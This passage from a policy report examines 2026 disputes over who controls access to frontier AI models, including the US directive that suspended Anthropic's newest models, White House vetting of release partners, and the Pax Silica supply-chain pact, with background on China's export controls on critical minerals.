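Akimitsu gives the five-year wait for power plants and notes that a new mine takes four to five years to build even when the deposit is known. The other rows are estimates. For comparison, TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in 2020 and began mass production there at the end of 2024.

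Losing a supplier may not cause harm quickly, even if the supplier would be slow to replace. If ASML stopped selling EUV machines, TSMC could keep using the ones it has until they needed parts or repairs. A government that withholds such equipment must wait for the effect, and the other side can use that time to retaliate or look for alternatives.

### When China restricted minerals

China began to require export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023. In December 2024 it banned exports of both to the United States, one day after Washington tightened its controls on chip technology. Each country could hurt the other's chip industry, but this did not stop either from restricting exports.

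The price of gallium outside China rose sharply, but no major chip maker is known to have stopped production, partly because companies had gallium in stock and could still buy it through other countries. The ban did not persuade Washington to drop its chip controls, and in November 2025 China suspended it for a year as part of a wider trade truce.

Rare earths gave China far more leverage. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets that contain them. Car makers soon ran short, and Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week in May. By then the United States was withholding aircraft engines from China, and the two governments agreed to a truce in June. Mutual dependence helped restore trade in this case because each side could seriously damage the other within weeks.

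Manufacturers can't easily do without rare-earth magnets. Akimitsu notes that ferrite, the main alternative, has about a tenth of the magnetic strength, and that manufacturers recycle less than 5 percent of old magnets. They can use less rare-earth metal in each product, and have already cut the amount by nearly 30 percent since 2010, but they can't stop using it altogether.

China's power over minerals comes mainly from its refineries, since many other countries have the ore. It holds 32 percent of the world's graphite reserves but processes 93 percent of the graphite. For cobalt the figures are 1.3 percent of reserves and 79 percent of refining. Producing gallium doesn't require separate mines, because it occurs in the ore that aluminium producers already process. A study that Akimitsu cites estimated that existing bauxite and zinc operations could supply five times as much gallium as the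 world now produces.

Companies have announced projects to recover gallium in six countries since 2023, including Australia, Canada and the United States. Their main problem is likely to be competing with China on price. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan gave up gallium production when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared, and China could lower its price again once the new plants opened. Akimitsu therefore suggests that governments guarantee to buy the output or set a minimum price. Taxpayers would then have to pay for plants that lose money whenever trade is normal.

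A stockpile may be a cheaper solution for gallium, since even a year's world output costs less than $1 billion at the price assumed above. But somebody has to buy the metal while China is still willing to sell it.

Mineral reserves give a country little bargaining power unless it also produces the minerals. Brazil has about a quarter of the world's reserves of both graphite and rare earths, but it produces almost none of either, so it has little to withhold.

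## Who decided on access to the strongest models in 2026

Until 12 June 2026, American developers decided for themselves who could use their strongest models. That afternoon, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop serving foreign nationals, and the company switched off its newest models the same day. Its customers lost access at once because they could not keep their own copies of a closed model. By the autumn, White House officials were asking American developers to withhold new models even from Britain, one of the closest American allies.

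### Anthropic chooses its users

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, which helps attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic therefore offered it only to selected organisations, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. It picked 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and about 40 other organisations that it did not name, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

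Few European governments got to see Anthropic's Mythos model. Politico spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic about Mythos, though it had not been able to test the model. Britain had tested it through its AI Security Institute, a government body that examines frontier models. The Decoder attributes the difference to expertise. The institute had £100 million of public money and more than 100 technical staff, and had already tested at least 16 models. The EU's AI Office was about as large but struggled to hire specialists because its pay scales were rigid.

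EU law was not much help either. Laura Caroli, who worked on the EU's AI Act, told Politico that Anthropic would have binding duties if it released Mythos on the market. But Anthropic had decided not to sell the model, so a threat to close the EU market would put little pressure on it.

The US government had no formal say over access in April, though it was already a customer. The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI on plans* reported in May that the National Security Agency was using Mythos.

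At the start of June, Europe seemed about to gain access to Mythos. Anthropic had agreed to give it to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). On 2 June the company announced that it was adding about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. The Free Press Journal lists India, Japan, France and Germany among the countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had consulted the US government about the expansion but set the entry requirements itself. Some foreign water and power companies were getting a security benefit from the American lead because a private company had chosen them.

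### The June directive

On the same day, President Trump signed an executive order on testing. Developers could let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and the order ruled out turning the process into a "licensing regime", according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

The government used compulsion ten days later, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public. Mythos 5, which only approved organisations could use, was the same model with some safeguards removed. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationalities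 in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 kept working.

Officials feared that people could get round the safeguards and misuse the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the company had received only verbal evidence and that other public models had the same abilities. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a fair and open process set out in law. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not easily judge the dispute. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said almost nobody in the cybersecurity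 industry thought the action had a factual basis.

### How a question typed in California becomes an export

Export controls mostly concern goods that cross a border, but they also cover knowledge. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. A company that teaches an Indian engineer in California to make a controlled engine part needs the same licence it would need to send the drawings to India. The ordinary rule exempts permanent residents, but Anthropic mentions no exemptions in its account of the directive.

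It is less obvious that the rule should cover a chatbot, because an engineer who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, not a copy of the model. The Commerce Department had earlier advised companies that letting customers use software on a remote server was generally not an export of that software. But the department can require a single company to get a licence by sending it a letter, without publishing a new rule. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the directive the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

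The law firm also warned customers about indirect use. If a company's sales software automatically sent requests to Fable 5, a German employee using that software could cause a deemed export without knowing that an AI model was involved.

American users lost the models along with foreigners because Anthropic did not know every user's nationality. The United States therefore gave up part of its own lead to deny it to others. If Anthropic had known this, only foreigners would have lost access, and the directive would have given the United States a national lead while it was in force.

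### Approved customers

Three days after the shutdown, G7 leaders met at Evian in France. At the opening dinner, representatives of several countries raised the idea of giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. They spoke mainly to Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. The partners could be countries or companies. Access granted to countries would be a benefit of alliance, whereas companies would each have to win Washington's approval.

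As OpenAI prepared to release GPT-5.6, the White House Offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy asked it to begin with a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The request had no legal force, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. It agreed, and on 26 June it offered the model to roughly 20 approved customers. It said publicly that such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

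The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a selected group on the same day that Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was "deciding company by company who gets access to the newest AI model". Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the group at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It included none of the foreign organisations that Anthropic had admitted on 2 June.

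The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick's letter freed both models from licensing, including for deemed exports, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

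- look for security risks and deal with them early;
- work with the government on procedures for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and wanted Europe to have its own AI.

### A list that officials denied keeping

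In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the administration was now deciding which organisations could use the newest models, citing two people familiar with the matter. A White House official denied this in the same story, saying the White House did not approve private companies' releases. The official added that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies", according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*. But Constantin writes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the partner lists of their cybersecurity programmes.

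Both accounts may be accurate in a narrow sense. The companies still made the legal decision to release a model, but they knew the Commerce Department could stop them by letter.

The administration finished its testing framework in August. It covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026), so it exempts open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that compete with Anthropic and OpenAI on price. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret in September. By then, companies were competing to become "trusted partners" with early access to new models, although the rules for joining were unclear, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto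 licensing system and asks whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Britain loses early access and gets it back

ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, about 100 days after Anthropic agreed to give it access. The agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). By September, Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not use, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

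Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior official's explanation: "Because they're American companies". Anthropic appears to have complied. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that, for the second time in a month, the company had not given the institute a new model.

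In 2026 a request from one White House office was enough to cut Britain off from the strongest AI models, whereas in 1946 Congress passed a law to cut it off from American atomic secrets. Britain had signed Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain pact, but this did not prevent the request.

The dispute ended much sooner than the atomic one. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that the administration had dropped its request. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had privately lobbied for this. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the institute regained early access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind is based in London but owned by an American company.

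British testers were working with at least one American developer again by the end of the year. On 1 December the institute published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their safeguards switched off, which it could not have done without OpenAI's help. Britain still had no legal right to test such models, and Congress had not given the administration's new role a basis in law. Trahan and other members had proposed bills that would let the government block dangerous models, but none had passed by early December.

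### How much users lost

These events support three conclusions about who holds the American AI lead. The government may hold it, since it can switch a model off, or the companies may, since the government needs what they make. Or the balance between them may hardly have changed, since most users regained access within weeks.

| Who lost access | To which model | Who kept them out | For how long |
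|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers worldwide | Fable 5 | Commerce Department, with Anthropic extending the ban to Americans | 19 days |
| Selected US companies and agencies | Mythos 5 | The same | 14 days |
| ENISA | Mythos | Commerce Department until 30 June, then unclear | About 100 days after Anthropic agreed |
| UK AI Security Institute | Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic, at the White House's request | At least a month |

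The harm depends on how long the model stays ahead of its rivals:

share of the lead missed = time without access / time until rivals offer something comparable

On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. An ordinary customer who lost Fable 5 for 19 days therefore missed 5 to 10 percent of that lead, though the real loss was probably smaller because the customer could still use Opus 4.8. ENISA's 100 days come to 27 to 55 percent. ENISA had OpenAI's models for part of that time, which also reduces its loss, but an agency that protects computer networks needs early access more than most customers do.

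Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, although its newest models were unavailable for the last 18 days of that period. Fable 5 had been on sale for only a few days and few customers had come to rely on it, so the growth doesn't show that a shutdown costs a company little revenue. If the same order had come a year later, it could have stopped work in thousands of companies.

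The disruption was brief for most users, but governments that want to defend themselves with American AI now know they can lose access without warning. This affects their plans even when the models are available.

### The company the Pentagon blacklisted

An earlier dispute is the best evidence that the government needs the companies. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. They eventually designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label the Pentagon had previously kept for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries. The label stops defence contractors from using the company's products in their military work.

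Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California suspended the designation, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation made under a different law.

Other parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's models. In May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies bypass the Pentagon's designation and use new Anthropic models. The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos while the rest of the department treated Anthropic as a risk. In June, federal agencies were among the first to regain access to Mythos 5.

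As a customer, the government had little power over Anthropic. The company's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, just over 1 percent of its revenue between July and September 2026. Anthropic could afford to lose that money, and it appears to have kept its limits on military use, since its June commitments did not include giving them up.

But the government depends on American developers as a group more than on any one of them. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. As long as several companies have models of similar quality, each has to worry that a rival will accept terms it has refused. A developer with a long lead over the others would be in a much stronger bargaining position.

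In June, Anthropic stood to lose a contract and was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove notes that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed the sale. Investors would have paid less for a company whose main product the government might switch off again.

The government and the companies each held part of the lead. The government could stop Anthropic from selling a model, but its threats did not make the company provide one on the Pentagon's terms. The government had the security benefits of going first and most of the bargaining power over allies, while the companies kept the revenue and the ability to build the next model.

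### Are these companies sovereign?

The political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in *The Technopolar Moment* (2021) that the largest technology companies exercise a form of sovereignty because they write the rules of digital space, which governments cannot fully control. After rioters attacked the US Capitol in January 2021, for example, Facebook and Twitter suspended President Trump's accounts, though no court order or law required it.

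Project Glasswing fits Bremmer's description well. Anthropic decided which countries' companies could check their water and power systems with the best available tool, and foreign officials had to negotiate with Anthropic much as they would with another state. The Pentagon dispute also partly supports his description, since few suppliers restrict how an army uses their product.

The June directive is strong evidence against him. A government has the final say in its own territory, and Anthropic thought the order was mistaken but obeyed it the day it arrived. It had little choice, because its managers, most of its staff and many of its data centres are in the United States. A social network that the government dislikes can invoke the constitutional protection of free speech, but it is less clear how far that protects a developer against an export control.

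Bremmer's later work, *The Technopolar Paradox* (2025), fits these events better. It describes technology companies and the American state as merging their power rather than competing for it. A hospital in India that loses access to a model may not be able to tell whether the company or the White House shut it out, and it has no vote in either. Anthropic and OpenAI do have something like sovereign power over foreigners, as long as Washington lets them use it.

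### Nationalising a laboratory

If the government already has a veto, it might go further and take over a developer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would run a project to build superhuman AI by 2027 or 2028. He thought a start-up could not protect such a system from foreign spies and should not have sole command of it. He expected the arrangement to be closer to the Pentagon's relationship with its contractors than to an outright seizure.

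Concern about spies has some support. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK institute, said in October that AI companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. But public ownership doesn't guarantee secrecy. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union while working on the Manhattan Project.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), worry more about concentrated power. Competing companies limit one another, and the government limits all of them. If one state project replaced the companies, the people who built the strongest AI would report to the same president who was supposed to supervise them. In June, the administration chose the approved customers under rules that nobody outside it could read, which makes this worry more concrete.

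Nationalisation would also face practical obstacles:

- The price would be enormous. The Constitution requires fair compensation, and investors valued Anthropic alone at about $1.5 trillion in November, roughly one and a half times what the United States spent on defence in 2025.
- The president would probably need Congress. When Truman seized the steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that he had no authority to do so.
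- A laboratory that excluded foreigners would lose much of its talent. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022 only 37 percent of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in the United States.

The government may not think a takeover is worth the trouble. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) that it would instead gain control of AI developers gradually, through rules, contracts and oversight. This fairly describes 2026, when the administration got early looks at new models, a say over their first users and promises to report misuse, without buying shares in Anthropic or OpenAI.

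Full state ownership would also give Washington the profits and the right to decide what the models may do, including for the military. Allies would have to seek access differently. A private developer wants foreign customers, so it has a reason to argue for their access, as Anthropic did when it tried to widen the use of Mythos 5.1. A state laboratory would not need their money, so allied governments would have to offer Washington something else.

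## Pax Silica: what a supply-chain alliance gives its members

Allied governments have plenty to offer Washington in return for AI, including chipmaking machines, memory chips, minerals, money and electricity. Pax Silica, a supply-chain pact launched in December 2025, is the State Department's attempt to organise that exchange. Its members want to build AI with partners they trust and to depend less on China. The pact had 25 signatories by August 2026, but signing did not entitle them to American models, chips or funding.

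### Who joined

Seven countries signed the founding declaration, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026): the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Some accounts list more because some countries attended the first summit without signing. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* counts the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates among the signatories, but Harici's *US forges ‘Pax Silica’ alliance to counter China in AI* reports that neither signed. Harici is probably right, since the Netherlands joined only in June 2026. Taiwan, the EU, Canada and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, attended as guests. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but few governments recognise it as a state.

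The UAE, Qatar, India and the Philippines joined in the first months of 2026. The largest expansion came at a second summit in Washington on 25 June, where Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who designed the initiative, announced that the European Commission, the Netherlands, Germany and Greece had joined. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama were due to sign that week, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). The newcomers brought ASML's lithography machines, several large mineral deposits and the Panama Canal.

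The EU signed 13 days after Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two newest models, and the ban was still in force. Asked about this, a State Department representative replied that "ensuring American technology dominance and protecting critical technologies are not mutually exclusive", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. Helberg did not answer the newspaper's questions about Anthropic, but said the United States was carefully managing the release of its most advanced models so that nobody could use them to attack its partners.

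The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents membership as a contribution to Europe's "tech sovereignty". The Commission had just adopted measures to strengthen Europe's own chip supply, so it was trying to reduce Europe's dependence on the American-led supply chain it was joining.

### What the texts promise

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is about a page long. Its signatories "encourage", "believe", "seek" and "intend". It contains no dates or sums of money, no penalty for a member that does nothing, and no procedure for settling disputes.

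The signatories say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. This commits each government only to try, and each can decide for itself whom it trusts. The declaration lists "frontier foundation models" among its areas for partnership, along with chips, minerals and energy, so the drafters had models in mind.

The June summit produced a second, looser text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which 35 countries signed. They support "pro-innovation" regulation, plan to cooperate on energy, minerals and skilled labour, and will "explore opportunities" to export AI systems together. American developers would gain if partners acted on their support for such regulation. Helberg had already said that the United States would resist "burdensome regulations" with effects outside the countries that impose them, according to New India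 Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*. The same article describes his enthusiasm for the American AI Exports Program, a government effort to sell American AI abroad.

An agreement without legal force can still have consequences. CoCom restricted exports to communist countries for more than forty years without a treaty. In a secret letter of 1986, Japan only recognised an expectation about chip sales, yet the United States imposed tariffs when progress was slow. The United States could treat a vague text as a promise because it was the larger market. A small member of Pax Silica would find that much harder if it did not get the access to models it expected.

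### The money

| Measure | Money | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration (December 2025) | None | Political statement |
| Pax Silica Fund (March 2026) | $250 million | Announced; no confirmed spending |
| AI Opportunity statement (June 2026) | None | Political statement |
| Cargo checks in Panama (August 2026) | Up to $50 million | Applications closed; no confirmed award |
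| San Francisco Declaration (November 2026) | No confirmed sum | Five working groups proposed |

The State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains, and hoped that private investors and state investment funds would add more. It still had to agree the allocation with Congress. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish whether Congress had approved the money or whether the department had spent any of it.

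The other sum is for a system to check and speed up cargo through Panama. IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) reported in June that the United States had committed $50 million in foreign assistance, probably the same money. The department did not invite applications until 12 August and gave applicants eight days to apply. The official listing showed total programme funding of $0, which may be a clerical error.

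Even if Washington spends all $300 million, that would not be enough to buy one of ASML's newest lithography machines, which cost more than $350 million each. Any large gain for members would have to come from private investment that would not have happened without the alliance, and it is too early to measure that.

The Panama project may matter more than its budget suggests. It would combine cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, and use AI to flag shipments that look risky. Qualifying shippers would get their goods through faster. Whoever runs the system could see much of the trade in AI equipment and influence which shippers get faster treatment. Farrell and Newman found these two kinds of power at the hubs of other networks. Customs officers would still make the legal decisions, and Bureaucracy Times notes that the rules on who may see the data are unsettled.

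### A hub in the Philippines

The first infrastructure project is a planned industrial zone of 16.2 square kilometres in the Philippines. Ragas, in *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*, sees it as a chance for Manila to turn its economic importance into closer defence ties. Many people who live near the site are less hopeful. More than 70 organisations have formed a network against the project, and tens of thousands of people have protested, according to Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*. They fear it will displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people and compete with farmers for water.

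The government estimates that the zone could use up to 90 million litres of water a day. At 150 litres per person, that would supply 600,000 people. The Philippine state may gain revenue and security from the zone while the burdens fall on a few districts, so a member country can benefit even if the people living nearby do not.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten members signed a further text at a retreat in San Francisco: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the EU were expected to follow within days, according to *Pax Silica. Usa e alleati firmano l'intesa per una IA protetta* (Vinciguerra, 2026).

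Members want to protect sensitive technology, including software, materials, components and manufacturing know-how, above all where it could help a hostile military or intelligence service. They also want to protect infrastructure such as ports, power supplies and communications networks, and they plan to coordinate against economic coercion. Five working groups will deal with innovation policy, the use of AI in industry, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and the security and resilience of AI.

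The declaration brings no immediate trade restrictions, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes. But Vinciguerra, citing the Financial Times, reports that the signatories agreed to draw up a joint list of AI technologies that need more protection. That list could become the most important part of Pax Silica. Members will gain some influence over export controls, which Washington now often sets before explaining them, if they can block exceptions to the list, as CoCom's members could. If Washington writes the list and the others adopt it, they will mainly take on more of the cost.

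Chinese state media reacted with hostility. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle" that is politicising the supply chain. The newspaper belongs to China's science ministry, so this is close to an official view.

### The August letter and China's offer

In August, Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed the AI Opportunity statement. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the draft, which tells these countries that they cannot belong to both Pax Silica and a rival framework. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," it reads, and it calls signing the declaration "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". The letter does not name China.

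Kazakhstan had prompted the letter. It joined Pax Silica in June and then China's framework, and is the only country known to have joined both. Its minerals make this awkward for Washington, which wants suppliers that China cannot influence.

Reuters could not find out when the letter would go out or whether its wording would change, and the State Department declined to comment on a leaked document. It is unclear whether Washington sent the letter and, if so, how the partners answered. Like most other members, Kazakhstan did not sign in San Francisco, so its absence proves little.

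China's main proposal for international cooperation is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang put forward in Shanghai in July 2025. China presented it as open to all countries and aimed it especially at developing ones. An action plan published at the same time promised shared open-source technology, help with digital infrastructure, and training. Li warned that AI could otherwise become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

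These are aspirations too, and a country doesn't need to join anything to download a Chinese open-weight model. But a model that nobody can withdraw is attractive to a country that worries about a repeat of June 2026, even if the model is less capable.

Exclusive membership would therefore weaken partners' bargaining position with the United States. A customer with a second supplier can bargain with the first. If Kazakhstan gave up its Chinese ties, it would have fewer alternatives the next time Washington wanted something from it, and the declaration does not oblige the United States to compensate it. Washington also has reason for concern, because a member of both groups could pass on technology or yield to Chinese pressure over minerals.

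### Who depends on whom

Supporters of Pax Silica argue that it benefits both the United States and its partners. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* says the United States needs other countries' minerals, factories, talent and investment, and that even an "America First" administration has recognised this. Partners, it argues, get investment, a market and protection against Chinese pressure. They also avoid the "digital sovereignty trap", in which countries try to build everything themselves and fall behind or turn to less secure suppliers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), writing about India, reports a tougher view of the group as a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain.

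Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, considers the dependence one-sided. A partner gives up control of what it contributes, such as machines, minerals or money. In return it gets access to models, which the US government can cut off within hours. The partner cannot stockpile this access the way a manufacturer can stockpile gallium.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy for middle powers, also finds little binding substance in Pax Silica. But he draws a different conclusion, which is that allies should integrate more deeply into the American supply chain, so that cutting them off would be expensive for the United States. Roughly, a cut-off is a bad bet for Washington when

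chance of retaliation × cost of retaliation > gain from the cut-off

Suppose Washington would gain $5 billion from cutting off a partner, and retaliation would cost it $20 billion. The threat of retaliation would deter Washington if it thought the chance of retaliation was above 25 percent. If deeper integration raised the cost of retaliation to $40 billion, any chance above 12.5 percent would be enough.

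Leicht's strategy depends as much on how likely a partner is to retaliate as on how much retaliation would hurt the United States. Retaliation usually hurts the country that retaliates, and a partner that sells more to American companies has more to lose by stopping. Leicht's argument is therefore less opposed to Ó hÉigeartaigh's than it looks. Ó hÉigeartaigh describes a partner that has nothing Washington would miss quickly, and Leicht wants partners to acquire something it would. Three members with different assets show how hard that is.

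| | Netherlands | South Korea | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives | Lithography machines; limits on sales to China | Most of the world's high-bandwidth memory | Money, electricity and building sites |
| Wants in return | A say over export controls | Orders and military protection | Advanced chips |
| Could withhold | New machines, parts and repairs | Memory | Investment, or power for data centres |
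| When the US would feel it (estimate) | Months to years | Weeks to months | Years for money, at once for power |
| Main constraint | ASML needs American parts | It needs American troops | It needs American export licences |

### The Netherlands

On paper, the Netherlands has the strongest asset of any member because the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* treats this bottleneck as central to Europe's position.

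Withholding ASML's machines would be a clumsy way for the Netherlands to put pressure on the United States. A ban on new machines would take effect slowly, while Dutch companies would feel the loss of an American model on the first day. Refusing parts and repairs would work faster, but many of the machines are in Taiwan and South Korea, which would suffer before the United States did. Washington could also respond by withholding the light sources from San Diego, without which ASML could not finish any EUV machines.

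Membership has not given the Netherlands much protection so far. Congress was already considering the MATCH Act when the Netherlands signed the declaration in June, and the Dutch government was still fighting the bill in November. The declaration does not prevent one member from applying its export controls to another member's companies.

The Dutch would bargain better as part of a European group. Germany supplies the mirrors and lasers in ASML's machines, and both countries and the EU have signed Pax Silica. Elcano argues that Europe's lack of a common chip policy weakens its bargaining power, and that the current US administration finds a divided Europe easier to deal with. A joint European threat would be more credible than a Dutch one, but governments would have to agree on it before a dispute began.

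South Korea could act faster. SK Hynix and Samsung make most high-bandwidth memory, and if South Korea withheld it, American chip designers would run short once they had used up their stocks. But South Korea may be unable to use this leverage against the United States, because it relies on the United States for its defence. In the 1970s, Washington used that reliance to make South Korea give up a plutonium plant.

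### The UAE and the Gulf deals

Money is easier to replace than memory or lithography machines, since American developers can raise it from many investors. The UAE's electricity and building sites are scarcer than money, because the country can add power for data centres faster than the United States can.

The UAE's main agreement with Washington is older than Pax Silica. In May 2025 the two governments announced an AI partnership and a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building the first gigawatt, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. In return the UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States that are at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

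The preliminary terms reportedly allowed the UAE to import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. G42 would get 100,000 of them, and American companies working in the UAE would get the rest. Washington moved more slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips for G42, about a third of its yearly share, and the same number for Humain, a Saudi state-backed company.

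Those approvals came a month before Pax Silica existed, and Saudi Arabia was not on The National's list of members in June 2026. The Gulf states got their chips by bargaining directly with Washington. They had also accepted its main condition in advance. G42 removed Chinese equipment from its systems and sold its Chinese investments before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, so the UAE had already largely made the choice put to others in the August letter.

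The UAE's deal is better than access to a model alone in one respect, because a chip in Abu Dhabi keeps working if relations with the US worsen, and Washington cannot recall it by letter. But American companies will run most of the chips, the best models on them will still be closed, and G42 will need new licences every few years to replace ageing hardware.

The UAE will also gain leverage over the United States if OpenAI and others come to rely on the campus, because the Emirati government could immediately cut off its electricity. Doing so would waste the UAE's own investment and probably end its supply of chips. This leverage also depends on how much computing American companies are willing to place in the Gulf. In 2026 the war with Iran stopped shipping through the Strait of Hormuz for several weeks, which gave those companies a reason to keep some of their computing elsewhere.

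## Intelsat and proposals for jointly owned AI

Some researchers want groups of countries to own an AI model together, whereas Pax Silica gives its members no share in one. One precedent is Intelsat, a consortium founded in 1964 that owned the first worldwide network of communications satellites and rented capacity on it to telephone companies and broadcasters.

### How Intelsat linked money, use and votes

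The United States could have built the satellites alone. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report by the research group Forethought, notes that American technology was far ahead. Comsat, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose, ordered the first satellite before the United States had any partners. But the United States needed foreign governments to allow ground stations on their territory and agree to reserve radio frequencies. President Kennedy also wanted a quick success in the space race and a network that reached developing countries. The likely alternative was a network owned by the American telephone company AT&T that served mainly rich countries.

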